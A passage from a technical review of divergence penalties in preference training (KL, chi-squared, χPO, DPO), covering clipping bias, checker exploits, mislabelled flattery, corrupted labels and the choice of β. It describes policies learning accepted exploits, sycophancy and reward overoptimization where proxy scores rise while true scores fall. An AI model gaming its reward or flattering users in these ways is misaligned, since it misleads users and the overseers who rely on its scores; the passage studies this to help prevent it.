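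Tang and colleagues also analyse the common practice of clipping each sampled log ratio at a threshold τ. Clipping makes the estimated objective less noisy, but it changes the objective by up to β times the average amount clipped off, and more samples don't remove that bias. Their rule balances noise and bias by clipping the largest log ratios, and the share clipped shrinks as the batch grows. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each and 95% confidence, the share is 4.4%.

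In the running example, this rule could remove most of the protection. The policy gives the overrated response 1% of the time, with a log ratio of 9.2, and every other response has a log ratio of about −0.01. Clipping the top 4.4% sets the threshold at 0.01, so the penalty on the overrated response falls from 9.2β to 0.01β. The rule would clip that response until the batch reached about 200,000 prompts. The rule minimizes a bound on the error in estimating a given policy's objective from a batch, and that bound doesn't include the effect of the weakened penalty on training.

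### Responses with equal scores

Even with perfectly matched data, a divergence penalty can't separate good responses from bad ones that have the same proxy reward. Let S be a set of responses to one prompt with the same proxy reward, such as every answer a checker accepts. For any policy, we can replace the density ratio of each response in S with the average ratio over S, weighted by π_ref.

- The total probability of S stays the same, so the average proxy reward does too.
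- KL and chi-squared are both averages of a convex function of w under π_ref. By Jensen's inequality, replacing some values of w with their average can't increase either one, and it lowers both unless the values were already equal.
- The largest density ratio can't increase either.

The best policy under a KL or chi-squared penalty therefore multiplies the probability of every response in S by the same factor, whatever the value of β. This is why correct answers and exploits kept their 30-to-1 ratio in the earlier automatic checker example. A ratio cap can leave several equally good policies when scores tie at its threshold, but it does not favour the ones that make honest answers more likely. A support constraint permits any split of probability among supported answers.

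*Wrong the Same Way* states this result for KL and points out that it applies to each prompt separately. The overall share of exploits can still rise, even if the ratio of exploits to correct answers stays the same on every prompt. Suppose the reference policy answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and never uses an exploit. On a hard prompt, it gives a correct answer 1% of the time and an accepted exploit 1% of the time. Exploits make up 0.5% of its output over the two prompts. As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches 100% correct answers on the easy prompt and an even split between correct answers and exploits on the hard one, so exploits approach 25% of its output.

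Networks that share weights across prompts depart from this ideal in both directions. *Wrong the Same Way* trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training reduced this to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on the other 63 problems and the resulting updates made it less likely. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% in the first case. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the difference.

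The 16.0% figure is unstable. One of the ten runs ended at 56%, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. But at three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. A widely accepted exploit is therefore more dangerous than the penalized optimum suggests. The paper also found that two checker repairs that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies 38 points apart, so it matters which errors developers fix first.

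Moya and colleagues explain why using the checker's verdicts more cleverly would not help. Two worlds could have the same prompts, model and checker, but the accepted answers that are correct in one would be the exploits in the other. Training produces the same record in both, so any penalty calculated from that record leads to the same update. If that update makes exploits rarer in one world, it makes correct answers rarer in the other.

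A KL penalty limits how far the probability of an exploit can move from its reference value. Moya and colleagues bound the change by √(KL/2) and show that, under idealized training from the reference policy, the KL is at most (1 − the initial acceptance rate)/β. If the checker accepts 60% of reference answers and β is 0.05, the KL is at most 8 nats, so the bound on the change is 2. This is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. At this acceptance rate, the bound is informative only when β exceeds 0.2.

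### Errors within the data

The reward model can also be wrong about common responses because the labels are wrong. Suppose annotators overrate flattery, and 20% of reference responses flatter the user. More comparisons from the same annotators would only make the reward model reproduce their mistake more precisely. A policy that always flattered would have a density ratio of 5, a KL divergence of 1.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 4. All three are lower than the values needed to raise success on a task from 10% to 90%, so a limit that allows that improvement also allows the policy to flatter in every response.

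Preference data can introduce a trait such as sycophancy without containing any example of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied pairs like those in *Olmo 3*, with preferred responses from one Qwen3 model and rejected responses from another. DPO on these neutral pairs made models more likely to agree with users. Agreement was much lower when the smaller Qwen3 model supplied the preferred responses and the larger one the rejected ones. Checking whether the data cover flattering responses would not have caught this, because the trait came from the contrast between the two models.

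The problem can remain even with accurate labels if some responses are thinly covered. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough error on the data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow the optimized policy to be bad. They show that similar problems remain when training includes a regularization penalty.

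The required accuracy depends on how rare the data's rarest responses are. In the running example, keeping the error on the one-in-a-million response below 0.1 would require a root-mean-square error of 0.0001, a tenth of the reward model's actual error. Developers who don't know how rare the rarest ones are can't tell whether the average error is low enough.

### Corrupted and private labels

*SquareχPO* adapts χPO's guarantee to preference data with unreliable labels. In its corruption model, each label comes from an arbitrary bad source with probability α, which is at most one half. The method keeps χPO's link between density ratios and rewards but changes the loss to the squared difference between the predicted probability of a preference and the recorded label. χPO's logarithmic loss has no upper limit, and one label that contradicts a 99.9% prediction produces a loss of 6.9. The squared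 loss for a label never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a bad label.

The same method handles labels that annotators keep private by randomized response. Each label is flipped with a known probability p before the developer sees it, so no single label reveals for certain what an annotator chose. To undo the flips on average, the learner multiplies the labels (coded as +1 and −1) by c = 1/(1 − 2p). The shortfall is then at most, up to a constant factor,

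e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C(π*) · [c · √(L/n) + √α],

with the symbols as in χPO's theorem. At p = 25%, c is 2, and the learner needs four times as many pairs to reach the same statistical error. The cost of privacy therefore disappears with enough data.

More data doesn't reduce the error from corrupted labels, because the √α term doesn't depend on the sample size n. Halving that term requires cutting α, the share of corrupted labels, to a quarter of its value. If someone tampers with the labels after they are flipped for privacy, the term becomes √(cα), which is 41% larger at a flip probability of p = 25%, because correcting for the flips also magnifies the tampering.

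The constants are again large. With R = 1 and 1% of labels corrupted, the second term is at least 0.74 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The corruption model also excludes the worst kind of shared mistake, where nearly all annotators misjudge a type of response, because α is at most one half for every label. The results are theoretical and, like χPO's, assume that the responses come from π_ref and that β suits the comparator.

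### Choosing β

The best β for χPO depends on the comparator's coverage coefficient, C(π*), and on the error ε in the learned reward differences. Developers can estimate how well a reward model predicts held-out preferences, but they would need the true reward to know which comparators are worth matching.

The table shows how much this matters. It uses the bound derived earlier, √C · ε + 2βC + ε²/(2β), with ε = 0.01.

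| β | Comparator with C = 4 | Comparator with C = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (suits C = 4) | 0.07 | 4.2 |
| 0.0005 (suits C = 400) | 0.12 | 0.70 |

When rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound of 4.2 guarantees nothing, because the expected rewards of two policies can differ by at most 1. A developer who chooses β for a well-covered comparator therefore has no guarantee against the poorly covered one, while choosing β for the poorly covered comparator weakens the guarantee against the well-covered one.

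Huang and colleagues prove that when the policies come from a class of reward models, a single β achieves the better rate against every comparator. They add that it is unclear how to find this β from data, since it depends on every policy's coverage and true reward. Held-out preference pairs don't solve this, because they test the reward model on the old responses. The most direct solution is to train policies with several values of β and have people judge their outputs, which requires new data.

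Some evidence suggests that chi-squared penalties tolerate a poorly chosen β better than KL penalties do. In the summarization experiment, χPO performed far better than DPO when β was reduced. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in their table are only one order apart. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment covered a hundredfold range, and chi-squared was again more reliable than KL. Both experiments used models of about a billion parameters, and neither shows that the same range of β would work on another task.

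### Reward models that generalize beyond their data

Density ratios don't measure how reward models generalize, so a tight limit on them can also prevent the policy from learning good responses that the reward model scores correctly.

*Olmo 3* reports results from training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of responses from two Qwen models. By density ratios, these responses probably cover the trained model's own responses very poorly, yet DPO raised its score from 57.6% to 62.7% on the AIME 2025 math competition and from 43.9% to 50.6% on a chat benchmark. Its score on MATH fell from 94.4% to 92.4%. Imitating the Qwen3 32B responses directly made the model worse, so the benefit came from the comparison between the paired responses. *Olmo 3* also reports that preference training had to be stopped early to get the best results.

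*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a reward directly on a policy as it changed during training. It calibrated a judge's scores on answers by four models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, then froze the judge and used it to train a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. It measured true accuracy by checking all 25,600 answers sampled in each run against an answer key hidden from the judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

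That result comes from a short run on questions with definite answers. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. Optimization pressure was therefore fairly weak, and a longer run might have exposed errors that this one didn't.

Other measurements show moderate losses in accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar prompts and responses to 65.7% after researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. In another, the implicit rewards learned by DPO lost up to 7% more accuracy than explicit reward models on responses from a different policy. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which mostly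 uses new prompts, than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, since models must pick the best of four responses in the new test but the better of two in the old one.

The survey also reports a case where a strict coverage requirement would have prevented progress. Researchers trained reward models only on easy problems, then used them to train a policy on harder ones. The policy reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for supervised training on the full dataset, including the hard problems. If the labelled data contain no hard problems, Tang and colleagues' prompt factor is infinite and their bound gives no guarantee, even though the rewards were good enough to help.

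Good generalization early in training can also give way to overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on medical grading rubrics and tested it on a separate set of medical prompts, HealthBench-Hard. The proxy score and a more trustworthy gold score rose together at first, so some of what the model learned carried over to the new prompts. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a similar test with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Stopping near the peak would have kept most of the benefit, but no one could have identified the peak from the proxy score.
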